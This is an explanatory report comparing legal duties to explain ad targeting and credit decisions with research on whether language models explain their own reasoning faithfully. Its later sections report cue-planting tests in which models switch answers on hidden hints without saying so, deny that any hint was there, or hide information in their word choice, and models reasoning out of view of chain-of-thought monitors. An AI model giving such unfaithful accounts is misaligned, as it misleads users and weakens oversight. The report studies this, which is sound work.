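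OpenAI could test whether a piece of information affects ChatGPT's answers by rerunning the question without it. Suppose ChatGPT has a saved memory that Anna's mattress is fifteen years old. If it mentions mattresses in 80 of 100 answers with the memory and in 30 of 100 without it, the memory clearly makes a mention more likely. But the one answer Anna got might have mentioned mattresses even without the memory.

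She may also wonder whether money influenced the advice. OpenAI says that ads run on separate systems and do not affect answers. Deda's results are consistent with this, since the advertiser's website was among the answer's sources in only 3.6% of cases, but they would not reveal a subtler bias, such as a general readiness to recommend buying things. Companies can steer a model this way. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes an experiment by Wu and colleagues in which most of 23 models, when gently nudged, recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much. This is not evidence that OpenAI does the same, but users cannot audit the answers for it, as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights objects in *OpenAI's New Business Model*. A record of OpenAI's instructions could expose such a nudge, but not a preference learned in training.

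### Asking ChatGPT about the ad

Anna would most naturally ask ChatGPT, "Why did I get that ad?" By default, ChatGPT has no access to the ads next to its answers. Unless its reply discloses this, it can only be a guess. The guess would probably sound sensible, because the conversation is about backs and the ad is for mattresses.

Anna can instead choose "Ask ChatGPT" from the ad's menu, which shares the ad with the model. OpenAI does not say that this also shares the hints, the bids or the reason the ad was selected. ChatGPT could therefore describe the mattress accurately, but its explanation of why she saw the ad might be a guess. Experiments on whether language models describe their own reasoning correctly have little bearing here, because a separate system chose the ad.

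ChatGPT has already got facts about ads wrong. In February 2026, days after the American test began, a reporter asked it where her ads were, and OpenAI said the chatbot's answer was wrong, according to AdExchanger's *I Asked ChatGPT Where My Ads Were* (2026). OpenAI could avoid many such errors by having ChatGPT fetch the text of "About this ad" and repeat it, but the explanation would then be only as good as that notice.

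### Google's AI search and Meta AI

Google began showing ads in AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, on desktop computers in May 2025. It also shows them in AI Mode, its conversational search. In Deda's data, 71% of the AI Mode ads came in pairs, and the advertiser's website was among the answer's sources in 11.5% of cases, about three times the share in ChatGPT. This doesn't necessarily mean that payment affects the answers, since a large retailer may be likely both to advertise and to be used as a source. Both features are part of Google Search, another very large search engine, so their ads raise the same question about notices as ChatGPT's. Google's separate chatbot, Gemini, had no ads in spring 2026, according to Search Engine Land.

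*Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026) reports that Meta announced it would use people's text and voice chats with Meta AI to target ads on its social networks, except in the EU, the UK and South Korea. A chat about camping might lead to a tent ad on Instagram. Meta promised not to use conversations about sensitive subjects such as health, so a chat about back pain should not lead to a mattress ad.

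This is harder for the user to work out than when an ad appears directly below an answer. A notice reading "your activity related to camping" would be true, but would not reveal that the activity was a conversation with a chatbot. If Meta extended the practice to the EU, it would find it harder than OpenAI to dispute its duty to explain the ad, because Instagram is clearly an online platform under Article 26.

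## Legal rights to an explanation of credit and other automated decisions

A badly chosen mattress ad does little harm, but a refused loan can keep someone from buying a car or a home. American law has required lenders to give reasons for refusals since the 1970s. Two EU laws now provide for explanations of a wider range of automated decisions.

Suppose Ben, who has just moved house in Columbus, applies for a $10,000 bank loan to repair his roof. The bank's software scores his application at 180 points. The pass mark is 200, so the bank turns him down.

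### What an American bank must tell Ben

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, the rule that implements it, require the bank to notify Ben of its decision within 30 days of receiving his completed application. The bank must either state its reasons or tell him that he can ask for them. The reasons must be specific and must be the principal ones. The bank cannot just write that he missed the required score or did not meet its internal standards.

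Regulation B's official commentary adds that the reasons a bank gives must relate to factors it actually scored. The bank can't leave out a principal reason, even if that reason would look odd to the applicant. But it doesn't have to list every factor, and the commentary says that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

If the bank used a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to name the agency that supplied the report and to tell Ben that he can get a free copy and dispute any errors. He can then check some of the facts behind the decision, which ad notices rarely allow.

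If the bank breaks the rules on notices, Ben can sue for his losses, punitive damages of up to $10,000 and his legal costs. A vague notice would not entitle him to the loan. Nobody checks a notice before the bank sends it, but regulators can inspect the bank's records. If Ben sues, his lawyers can demand the scoring data.

### How the bank gets from a score to a reason

A traditional scorecard adds up points for each factor. To work out where Ben lost points, the bank has to compare him with somebody, and the commentary accepts two comparisons. The bank can use the average for applicants who scored at or just above the pass mark, or the average for all applicants. With invented figures, the scorecard might look like this:

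| Factor | Ben | Applicants who just passed | All applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 60 | 62 | 90 |
| Share of credit card limit used | 50 | 55 | 70 |
| Time at current address | 10 | 30 | 25 |
| Income | 60 | 55 | 50 |
| Total | 180 | 202 | 235 |

Compared with people who barely passed, Ben lost the most points on his time at his address (20), followed by his card use (5). Compared with all applicants, he lost the most on his payment history (30), followed by his card use (20). If the bank gives two reasons, it will cite his card use under either method, but the main reason will be his time at his address under the first and his payment history under the second.

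Both notices would be correct and would follow from a method the commentary allows. But Ben might respond to the first by waiting a few years and to the second by paying his bills on time.

Machine learning makes credit decisions harder to explain because a model may combine hundreds of inputs, and the effect of each can depend on the others. Lenders then can't read each input's effect from a column of points. They can instead use a method such as Shapley values, which estimates an input's contribution by averaging how much the score changes when that input is added to different combinations of the others. The result depends on the comparison group, and it can divide the contribution between correlated inputs, such as income and rent, in surprising ways.

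Some evidence suggests that such methods can work. FinRegLab, a non-profit research group, worked with Stanford researchers to test explanation tools on lending models for *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2022). Some tools reliably identified inputs that had led to refusals, but the quality depended on the tool and on how people used it. The study tested only the tools, so it doesn't show how often the notices that lenders send are accurate.

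### The withdrawn guidance on complex algorithms

In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US regulator for consumer lending, once told lenders that they must give specific reasons when they use complex algorithms, even if they do not understand their own models. According to JD Supra, buying the model from another company did not excuse them.

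The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023–03* (2023) said that lenders could tick a reason on the checklist in the regulator's sample forms only if it accurately described why they had refused credit. A lender that cut someone's credit limit because of particular purchases, for example, would probably have to give more detail than "purchasing history".

The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars among the dozens of documents the agency withdrew on 12 May 2025. According to the law firm Krieg DeVault, the agency reasoned that nobody should rely on guidance that went beyond the law, and that even lawful guidance should return only if it is needed to reduce the burden of compliance.

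The withdrawal did not change the Act or Regulation B, and neither contains an exception for complex models. A bank that told Ben its model was too complicated to explain would still be breaking the rule. But lenders no longer have a clear statement of how the regulator reads the rule, and the regulator may be less eager to enforce it.

### A phone contract for €10 a month

In the EU, Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. Lawyers disagreed for years about whether this included a right to have an individual decision explained. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in February 2025 that it does.

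In the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone operator refused to give a woman known as CK a €10-a-month contract, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When CK asked how the company had reached its assessment, she learned her score and that certain socio-demographic data had been "given equal weighting".

This explanation may well have been false. The information she received suggested that her credit was very good, but she had been assessed as unable to afford €10 a month. The court in Vienna saw clear signs that the company's information was "contrary to the facts", and worried that the right to an explanation would be useless if companies could give incorrect answers.

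CK noticed the problem because she knew she had been refused, which was inconsistent with a good score. Ben's notice about reaching adults in the United States is consistent with almost any ad. But CK had great difficulty getting a better answer. An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the law. The city of Vienna then declined to enforce the ruling, although the company had given her no further information, and CK had to go to court again. The CJEU's judgment came more than five years after the first ruling, and it only told the Austrian court how to interpret the law.

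### Why a formula is not enough

An expert consulted by the Austrian court had said that CK would need the data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. He also proposed giving her a list of scores calculated under the same rule over the surrounding year, so that she could check the company's account.

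The CJEU, by contrast, held that people are entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so a company can't meet the duty by sending a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation. A company also isn't excused from explaining because its system is complex.

The words "actually applied" require the explanation to be faithful, so a plausible account of how credit scoring normally works would not be enough. The right exists so that people can contest the decision, and they can hardly do that by arguing against reasons that played no part in it.

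For scoring, the judges suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. Suppose Anna applies for the same loan as Ben, from a bank in Berlin with the same scorecard, and also gets 180 points. The bank might tell her that three years at her current address would have earned her 20 more points and a loan. This is more useful than being told only "length of residence", because she learns how much the factor mattered.

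The judgment does not specify which changes a company has to describe, so the bank still has some choice. If Anna could also have gained 25 points by using less of her credit card limit, either change would have got her the loan. A bank that preferred not to discuss one factor could mention only the other.

Making an explanation easy for Anna to understand also conflicts with making it easy to verify. The short answer suits her, but an expert checking whether it is true would much rather have the formula.

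### Trade secrets

Dun & Bradstreet argued that it could not reveal more without giving away a trade secret. The GDPR does protect trade secrets, but the CJEU held that a company cannot decide for itself to withhold information on that ground. If it considers information protected, it must give that information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. The CJEU also found that an Austrian law was incompatible with the GDPR because it generally excluded access whenever access would compromise a business secret.

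Somebody outside the company therefore sees the facts even if Anna does not. The authority can in any case demand all the information it needs for its work, and can fine a company that breaks the rules. Anna can also claim compensation in court. But the judgment does not require anyone to check explanations routinely, so a false explanation that raises no suspicion may never reach an authority.

The right applies to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects, which excludes most ads. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the judges widened the first condition. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that a credit score itself counts as an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A bank therefore cannot avoid the GDPR by having an employee pass on a refusal that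 the score effectively determined. But if an employee examines Anna's case and decides for herself, Article 15(1)(h) may not help Anna.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act is meant to cover more of these mixed decisions. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* page, the organisation using the system (the deployer) must give people "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main points. The decision must rest on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III of the Act, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

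*Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO* (Wendehorst and Dorffner, 2025), a legal opinion for the Austrian government, goes through the list. The list includes systems for credit scoring, hiring, university admissions, exam grading, life and health insurance, public benefits and asylum. It leaves out systems for detecting financial fraud, and Article 86 itself excludes safety components of critical infrastructure.

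The list also includes AI systems for targeting job ads, which in theory connects Article 86 to the skewed job ads that Ali and colleagues found on Facebook. But the right belongs to a person affected by a decision, and someone who never saw an ad has no obvious decision to ask about. She would also have to show that missing one ad affected her significantly.

A scorecard as simple as Ben's might not count as an AI system, so suppose that a machine-learning model produced Anna's 180 points and a loan officer then refused her application. Under Article 86, the bank would have to tell Anna what part the score played and what else mattered, for example that the officer also had doubts about her employment contract. This goes beyond the GDPR in one respect, because it covers the human part of the decision. It is less clear how much the bank would have to reveal about how the model arrived at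 180.

Wendehorst and Dorffner think that Article 86 applies to any use of a system that can substantially influence the outcome, but concede that the SCHUFA ruling removed much of the need for the article. An opinion piece from the research programme AlgoSoc also calls the added value of Article 86 questionable if the GDPR already contains a right to an explanation, but argues that it can still be useful. Article 86 does not apply where another EU law already provides the same right. One such law is a 2023 directive on consumer loans, which member states were due to apply from November 2026. It entitles applicants to an explanation when a credit check involves automated processing. Article 86 may therefore matter more for jobs, schools and benefits than for credit.

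Enforcement of Article 86 of the AI Act is uncertain. The Act sets maximum fines for breaches of many of its duties, but not for breaches of Article 86. Wendehorst and Dorffner conclude that member states must still provide effective penalties of their own. People can complain to the authority that supervises AI systems, though Wendehorst and Dorffner doubt that this counts as a remedy. Austria also has a cheap conciliation procedure for consumers, which produces a proposed settlement that either side may reject. They found that it generally requires an existing contract, which a person refused a loan does not have.

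*Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, demands that explanations under Article 86 of the AI Act enable people to challenge decisions effectively. The CJEU interpreted the GDPR the same way, and the AI Act's preamble also describes the explanation as a basis for people to exercise their rights. A court would probably expect more than a statement that the bank "took the score into account".

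### When Article 86 applies

Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, kept that as the general starting date. But it postponed the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk, along with most duties for such systems, to 2 December 2027. The FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives the same two dates.

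As a result, people have a right concerning high-risk systems before any Annex III system is legally high-risk. In practice, the right almost certainly starts in December 2027. Another amended provision, Article 111(2), exempts systems already on the market before the high-risk rules begin, unless their design changes significantly afterwards, and every system in use today falls into that group. Someone could argue that Article 86 already applies, because it refers to systems "listed in Annex III" and the list exists, but the exemption makes this argument hard to use.

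For some people, the right to an explanation under Article 86 will start even later. If Anna's bank installs a scoring system in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design, she may have no such right. The exemption also covers further copies of the same model sold after the deadline. But systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

The separate duty to tell people that a high-risk system was involved in a decision about them has also been postponed. Without it, many people would not know they had a reason to ask for an explanation.

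### The four duties compared

| Law | What the company must explain | Who must explain it | Who can demand the underlying facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSA, Article 26 | The "main parameters used to determine the recipient" of an ad | The platform | The Commission and national regulators |
| US Regulation B | The specific, principal reasons for refusing credit | The lender | Regulators, and a court if the applicant sues |
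| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | "Meaningful information about the logic involved" | The company responsible for the data processing | The data protection authority and the courts |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The AI system's role and the "main elements of the decision" | The organisation using the system | The supervising authority and the courts |

The wording is very similar. "Main" and "principal" both let the company leave things out, and in every case the company that made the choice also writes the explanation. Article 26 also requires "meaningful information". A court could borrow the CJEU's reading and require platforms to disclose the parameters they actually applied. But it might hesitate, because the CJEU based that reading on a person's right to contest a decision, and the DSA gives Anna no right to contest a sofa ad.

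That difference in purpose probably matters more than the wording. A refused loan is a single decision that Ben knows about and has good reason to pursue, while he may see a hundred ads in a day and care about none of them. The law also limits what lenders may consider. Wendehorst and Dorffner note that the EU's new consumer credit rules bar lenders from using health data or information from social networks to assess an applicant, so an explanation that mentioned either would give Anna grounds for a legal claim.

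Courts can also check an explanation in ways that readers of ad notices cannot. CK could not inspect Dun & Bradstreet's scoring, but a judge could appoint an expert and order the company to cooperate. This is slow and expensive, and few people would go to court over a phone contract. Still, a lender has to allow for the possibility that an applicant will, and that the court will compare its explanation with its records.

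### Reasons that are true but uninformative

Credit notices can be as uninformative as ad notices. Regulation B's commentary allows a bank to write "length of residence" without adding that Ben's was too short, let alone how long would have been enough. The bank would comply with the law, but Ben would learn little about how to get a loan. YouTube's "Your age" is a very similar explanation for an ad.

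Part of the answer is that Ben was refused, so he knows that whatever the notice lists counted against him. He can therefore work out that he has not lived at his address for long enough. "Your age" under an ad gives no such clue. The bank also has to choose the reasons that counted most against him, whereas Facebook's early notices showed the attribute that the most people shared. And Ben can act on the reason by paying off his credit card and applying again.

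This works well for familiar factors like card use, but less well for a model trained on shopping habits, because "purchasing history" would not tell Ben which purchases counted against him or why. The 2023 circular addressed that problem, and its withdrawal strengthens the objection.

Outsiders can test ad notices more easily than credit notices. Andreou and colleagues could test Facebook's notices because anyone can buy an ad and choose its audience. A researcher cannot set a bank's lending criteria, and submitting invented loan applications could amount to fraud. Outsiders therefore know much less about how often credit notices are false than they do about ad notices, even though a false credit notice has greater consequences.

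## Whether language models describe their own reasoning correctly

A court can compare a bank's reasons for refusing a loan with the scores in the bank's files, but there is no such file for a chatbot's answer. Suppose Anna asks ChatGPT why it brought up her mattress when she had only mentioned a sore back. ChatGPT might reply that old mattresses are a common cause of back pain. That explanation is plausible, but the real cause may have been a saved memory about the age of her mattress, or an instruction to suggest things she could buy.

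### Asking a model why

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and computes each token from all the text before it. When Anna asks why it gave its answer, the model computes an explanation the same way, from the conversation so far, including its own earlier reply. It has no stored record of its reasons to look up. If she pasted the conversation into another company's chatbot and asked the same question, she would probably get a similar explanation, even though that chatbot had no part in the original answer.

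When a language model explains an earlier answer, it could in principle draw on traces of the computation that produced it, because the model either processes its earlier words again or reuses intermediate results from the first time. But models learn to explain themselves largely from explanations that people wrote and from training that rewards answers people like, and neither requires an explanation to match the computation. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) considers it unlikely that such explanations reflect genuine introspection. It also notes that asking for an explanation can change the decision itself, since prompting models to explain their predictions has affected the predictions' accuracy.

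An explanation given after the answer is only one kind Anna might be offered. Many models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The model reads this text while composing its answer, so the text can influence the result. Researchers can also use a separate tool to examine the model's internal activity (the numbers it computes between input and output) and describe what they find. Such a tool does not rely on the model's own account, though it can make mistakes.

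A chain of thought is closer to the decision than an explanation given afterwards, but it can still mislead. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) distinguishes three ways this can happen. The model may have already settled on an answer and write a justification for it. It may need the extra computation that comes with writing more text, while the words describe something else. Or it may hide information in its choice of words. Researchers need a different test for each. To catch justifications, they plant a cue and check whether the reasoning mentions it. They alter or shorten the reasoning to see whether the answer depends on it, and they paraphrase it to see whether the exact wording carried hidden information.

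### Planting a cue

The cue test dates from 2023, when Miles Turpin and three colleagues published *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), Turpin's team added misleading features to questions, such as an answer attributed to an authority or a pattern in the position of the right answers. These features systematically influenced the models' answers, but the models' reasoning did not mention them.

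Young's own version has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again, adding a hint that points to a wrong answer.
3. Keep the case only if the model switches to the answer in the hint.
4. Check whether its reasoning acknowledges the hint.

Suppose a tester asks a model which planet has the shortest day, and the model correctly picks Jupiter. The tester then adds that a Stanford professor of astronomy believes the answer is Venus. The model switches to Venus and explains that Venus spins very fast. The professor's opinion changed the answer, but the explanation doesn't mention it. The reason it gives is also false, because Venus spins more slowly than any other planet.

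This works like buying an ad with known targeting, because the tester plants the professor and so knows one thing that a complete explanation has to mention. The third step is necessary because a model can ignore the professor, whereas Facebook was supposed to apply the advertiser's criteria. It also makes this test stronger than the one on TikTok's recommendations, because the tester can remove the cue and see what changes. The TikTok test could expose invented actions but could not confirm real causes.

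Suppose the tester asks 200 questions and the model switches to the professor's wrong answer on 60 of them. If its reasoning acknowledges the professor in 15 of those cases, the acknowledgement rate is 15/60, or 25%. The other 140 questions do not count because nothing suggests the professor affected those answers.

Some of the 60 switches may be due to chance, since a model may not answer the same question the same way each time. The tester can estimate how many by repeating the questions without the professor. If the model switches to the same wrong answers 6 times, the professor probably caused only about 54 of the 60 switches. If all 15 acknowledgements are among those 54, the corrected rate is 15/54, or 28%.

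### How often models acknowledge the cue

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 Anthropic paper, used six kinds of hint to test reasoning models, which are trained to produce long chains of thought. Young reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hints that had influenced the model 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time. Reasoning that omitted the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so length is not evidence that a model's reasoning includes what influenced it. When further training led models to exploit hints more often, their reasoning mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

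Young then tried similar hints on twelve models whose weights anyone can download, with 498 questions per model. The five kinds of text hint changed the answer in 10,276 runs, about a third of the total. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size made little difference.

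| Hint | Changed answers | Acknowledged, according to Claude | Acknowledged, by the looser method |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer in an earlier conversation" | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
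| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The looser method accepted any reasoning that contained certain phrases, such as "the professor believes", and sent the rest to three other models. The stricter method used Claude to judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint. This difference probably explains the large gap between their results for the professor hint. Almost every chain of thought mentioned the professor, but Claude classified the stated argument in nearly half of them as resting on something else. A reader could conclude from such a text that the model had considered the professor's opinion but reached its answer independently.

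The rates also depend on how testers word the hints. Young measured a rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, almost twice Anthropic's figure, and suggests that more explicit hints, changes to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement could explain the difference. A single percentage is therefore of little use for judging a model without details of how it was tested.

Anna would usually read the answer and not the full chain of thought, which developers are reluctant to release because competitors could train on it. Using a rough keyword count, Young found that about 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, against 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young concludes that models suppress the acknowledgement. That may be too strong, because the prompt asked them only to select an answer, and a short answer has little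 room to explain how it was reached. But users do get short answers, and most of the answers in the study left out the hint even though it had changed the result.

Besides leaving influences out of their explanations, models sometimes deny them. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which models stated "I don't see any hints in this question" while using the hint to answer. Such an explanation is incorrect as well as incomplete, so asking a model directly about a suspected influence doesn't establish whether it affected the answer.

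Testers have usually put the planted cue in the user's message, as *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) points out, and its own results indicate that where and how a cue is delivered affects how faithfully a model describes its reasoning. Users are most likely to worry about influences delivered differently. A company that wanted its chatbot to favour a sponsor's flights, for example, would put that preference in the chatbot's hidden instructions. A high acknowledgement rate for cues in the user's message would not show that the chatbot discloses such an instruction.

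Models may also acknowledge hints more often when the hints look improper. In a study by Cornish and Rogers that Young cites, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Most influences on an ordinary answer are helpful or neutral, so tests with suspicious hints may overstate how often models usually acknowledge what influenced their answers.

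### What a missing cue proves

A cue test can only reveal whether a model omits the cue that the tester planted. A model that always acknowledges that cue may still leave out many other influences, and the rest of its explanation may be true even when it omits the cue. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint, because incomplete reasoning is different from unfaithful reasoning. Facebook's early notices were incomplete in this way when they showed only one of two real criteria.

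The distinction is fair, but it is of limited help to the reader. Removing the professor would have restored the right answer about Jupiter, so he was the most useful influence to mention. An explanation can correctly list several minor influences and still mislead the reader about what to question.

Testers also run out of cases as models improve. A model that always ignores the professor's hint gives them no switched answers to examine. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, call this a vanishing signal. They quote Anthropic's documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the company admits that it had no viable dedicated evaluations of faithful reasoning. A model that resists planted hints is more reliable in one respect, but its explanations may be no better.

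Chains of thought may become less informative because models rely on them less. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. Without it, GPT-6 Astra solved competition problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while earlier models managed problems that would take about 6 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links this ability to how well a model predicts text before any further training, which suggests that the ability will keep growing as models improve.

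### How a model adds 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic used a tool called circuit tracing to follow the computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model added 36 and 59, it worked along two paths at once. One path estimated that the sum was around 92. The other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum must end in 5. Together these gave 95.

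When asked how it had got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, write down the 5, carry the 1, and add the tens. This ordinary after-the-fact explanation was wrong about what the model had done, probably because the model learned to explain addition from people's explanations but developed its own way of adding that helped it predict the right number. Its training did not require the explanation to match the method it used.

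Circuit tracing is also imperfect. It replaces parts of the model with a simpler approximation that researchers can interpret, so it may miss some of the computation. But the tracing results would have to be badly wrong for the model's explanation that it carried the 1 to be true.

The schoolbook explanation does justify the answer, because anyone who follows it will get 95. That is enough for many purposes. Someone who asks for a proof, or for code she can run, can check the result, so it doesn't matter to her how the model arrived at it.

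A reasonable justification is not enough when the question is how a system treated someone. If a bank's model refuses Anna a loan because of her postcode, the bank might justify the refusal by her card debts. Those debts might be a good reason to refuse her, but she would still be unable to challenge the use of her postcode, so this justification would not satisfy the CJEU's ruling on credit scoring.

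People often can't say how they do mental arithmetic, and a loan officer asked about last month's refusal will also put together an account after the event. It would be unreasonable to expect perfect self-knowledge from software, but people's poor self-knowledge is also a reason why courts ask for documents as well as testimony. A model is easier to test than a loan officer, because researchers can give it the same case a hundred times with one fact changed, without the earlier attempts affecting its answers.

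### Predicting what the model will do next

Mayne and colleagues judge an explanation by whether it helps someone predict the model's behaviour in similar cases. If a model's explanation for classing a patient as healthy is his age, a reader should be able to guess how the model would class an older patient with the same symptoms.

They asked 18 models to classify cases from real datasets, for example whether a patient had heart disease or whether someone earned more than $50,000. Each model gave an answer and an explanation. Other models then tried to predict its answer for a case that differed in at most two features, once without the explanation and once with it. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

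gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If predictors are right 80% of the time without the explanation and 86% with it, the explanation removes 30% of their errors (0.06 ÷ 0.20), a gain of 30%. Across all the datasets combined, the gain ranged from 11% for the worst of the 18 models to 37% for the best. Averaged over the models, it ranged from 6% for moral dilemmas to 43% for diabetes.

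So the explanations contain information about how the models decide. To test whether this information comes from self-knowledge, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family (a series of related models, such as GPT-5) that had given the same answer. The gain fell only slightly, for instance from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family and from 35.0% to 33.2% for Google's Gemma 3. The models' own explanations were consistently better, which is evidence of some self-knowledge, but around nine-tenths of the benefit came from having any sensible explanation of the answer.

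Between 5% and 15% of explanations misled all five predictors. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to drive on, explaining that with equal numbers it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. Both choices killed the men, so the stated principle had not decided the outcome, but a reader who saw only the first explanation could not have known that.

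Hidden bias was not the main source of misleading explanations. In the income task, changing a person's education or occupation made misleading explanations more likely, while changing their sex, race or age did not. The researchers think the main problem is that models have difficulty describing how they use the most relevant factors. This still matters to someone refused a loan, because she needs to know about those factors.

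A model can also try to say what change in the facts would have led to a different decision, which is the form of explanation the CJEU suggested for credit scores. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) had models edit a text so that their own verdict would change, and checked whether it did. Larger models did better. One prompting method, built around the reasons a person might give, produced smaller edits that looked more convincing to people but changed the verdict less often. A company that chose its prompts by how much customers liked the results could therefore end up with less faithful explanations.

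### Causes that nobody planted

The real causes of a model's answers can be stranger than planted hints. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that searches for unexpected behaviour in answers to real users' prompts, then edits the prompts to find the cause. Each investigation costs about $1–2.

In one case, a user asked for an explanation of a short animation script containing a function, randomNum(max, min), that picks a random whole number. Given the inputs 10 and 2, the function returns a number from 2 to 11, but Google's Gemma-3-27B gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 attempts. The names "max" and "min" caused the mistake. When the investigators renamed the inputs "a" and "b" and changed nothing else, the model made it once in 30 attempts.

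Few programmers would have suspected the names, and a reader who asked the model about its mistake would have had no reason to expect the right diagnosis. The experiment found the cause without relying on the model's own explanation. The drop in errors from 26 in 30 to 1 in 30 leaves little doubt that the names mattered, though it doesn't show how the model processed them.

Karvonen and colleagues used thousands of such cases to test three tools that translate a model's internal activity into words. None of the tools improved another model's predictions of whether a given edit would change the behaviour. Their output usually covered both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. A judge found that one tool's output explicitly stated the cause in 0.6% of the cases where the edit had changed the behaviour.

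The same kinds of tool have helped researchers find odd habits that someone had deliberately trained into a model, where the habit stands out. The negative result also covers only tools that read internal activity without changing it. Still, an auditor could not yet use these tools to check independently why a chatbot gave an ordinary answer.

### Training models to explain themselves

If models explain themselves badly because their training doesn't reward accurate self-explanation, developers could start rewarding it. They would need to know the right explanation, which experiments can partly reveal. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) uses small edits to find out what affects a model's answer. In its example, the word "secretly" changes a model's judgment of a character called Jordan from a generous colleague to someone taking credit, so a faithful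 explanation should mention that word. If the edit had changed nothing, a faithful explanation would not cite it as a reason.

Karvonen and colleagues trained models on the simpler task of answering yes or no when asked whether a particular edit would change their answer. The models improved substantially, even on planted hints and other material they had not trained on. This is encouraging because earlier methods often produced gains that did not extend to new material. According to the paper, one method that gained 35 percentage points with planted hints gained only 2 on ordinary test questions.

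The trained models did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 did by reading the same conversation from outside. A second model trained on the same data about the first predicted the first model's behaviour just as well. The training had apparently taught facts about how the first model tends to behave, which any other model could learn too, without giving it a view of its own workings.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) got a different result in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. They trained models to describe what their internal features represent, how their internal activity affects the output, and which words in a prompt influenced the answer. A model generally learned to explain itself better than another model learned to explain it, even when the other model was much more capable. Two of these three tasks are directly about the model's internals, so privileged access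 may help more there than with yes-or-no questions about edits. Mayne and colleagues' swaps also suggest a small advantage. Models probably have some access to their own workings, but nobody has shown that it is enough to make an ordinary explanation dependable.

Training models to write full explanations has worked less well. Karvonen and colleagues found that a large model became better at attributing its answers to planted hints, improving from 59% to 68% accuracy, while a small one did not improve. In other cases, the new explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they made confident, specific claims that were often wrong. People trusted even a made-up explanation of how a diet app worked, so explanations that become more detailed without becoming equally more accurate could do more harm than vague ones.

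Models' reports of their current state are no more reliable. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) had four frontier models report on their internal state while they worked on a task. The researchers offered them a tool that had no bearing on the task but whose description suggested relief. A report based on the model's real state should have stayed the same, but all four models' reports shifted. In two of them, the effect persisted despite an explicit instruction not to be swayed by the description.

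### What Anna can rely on

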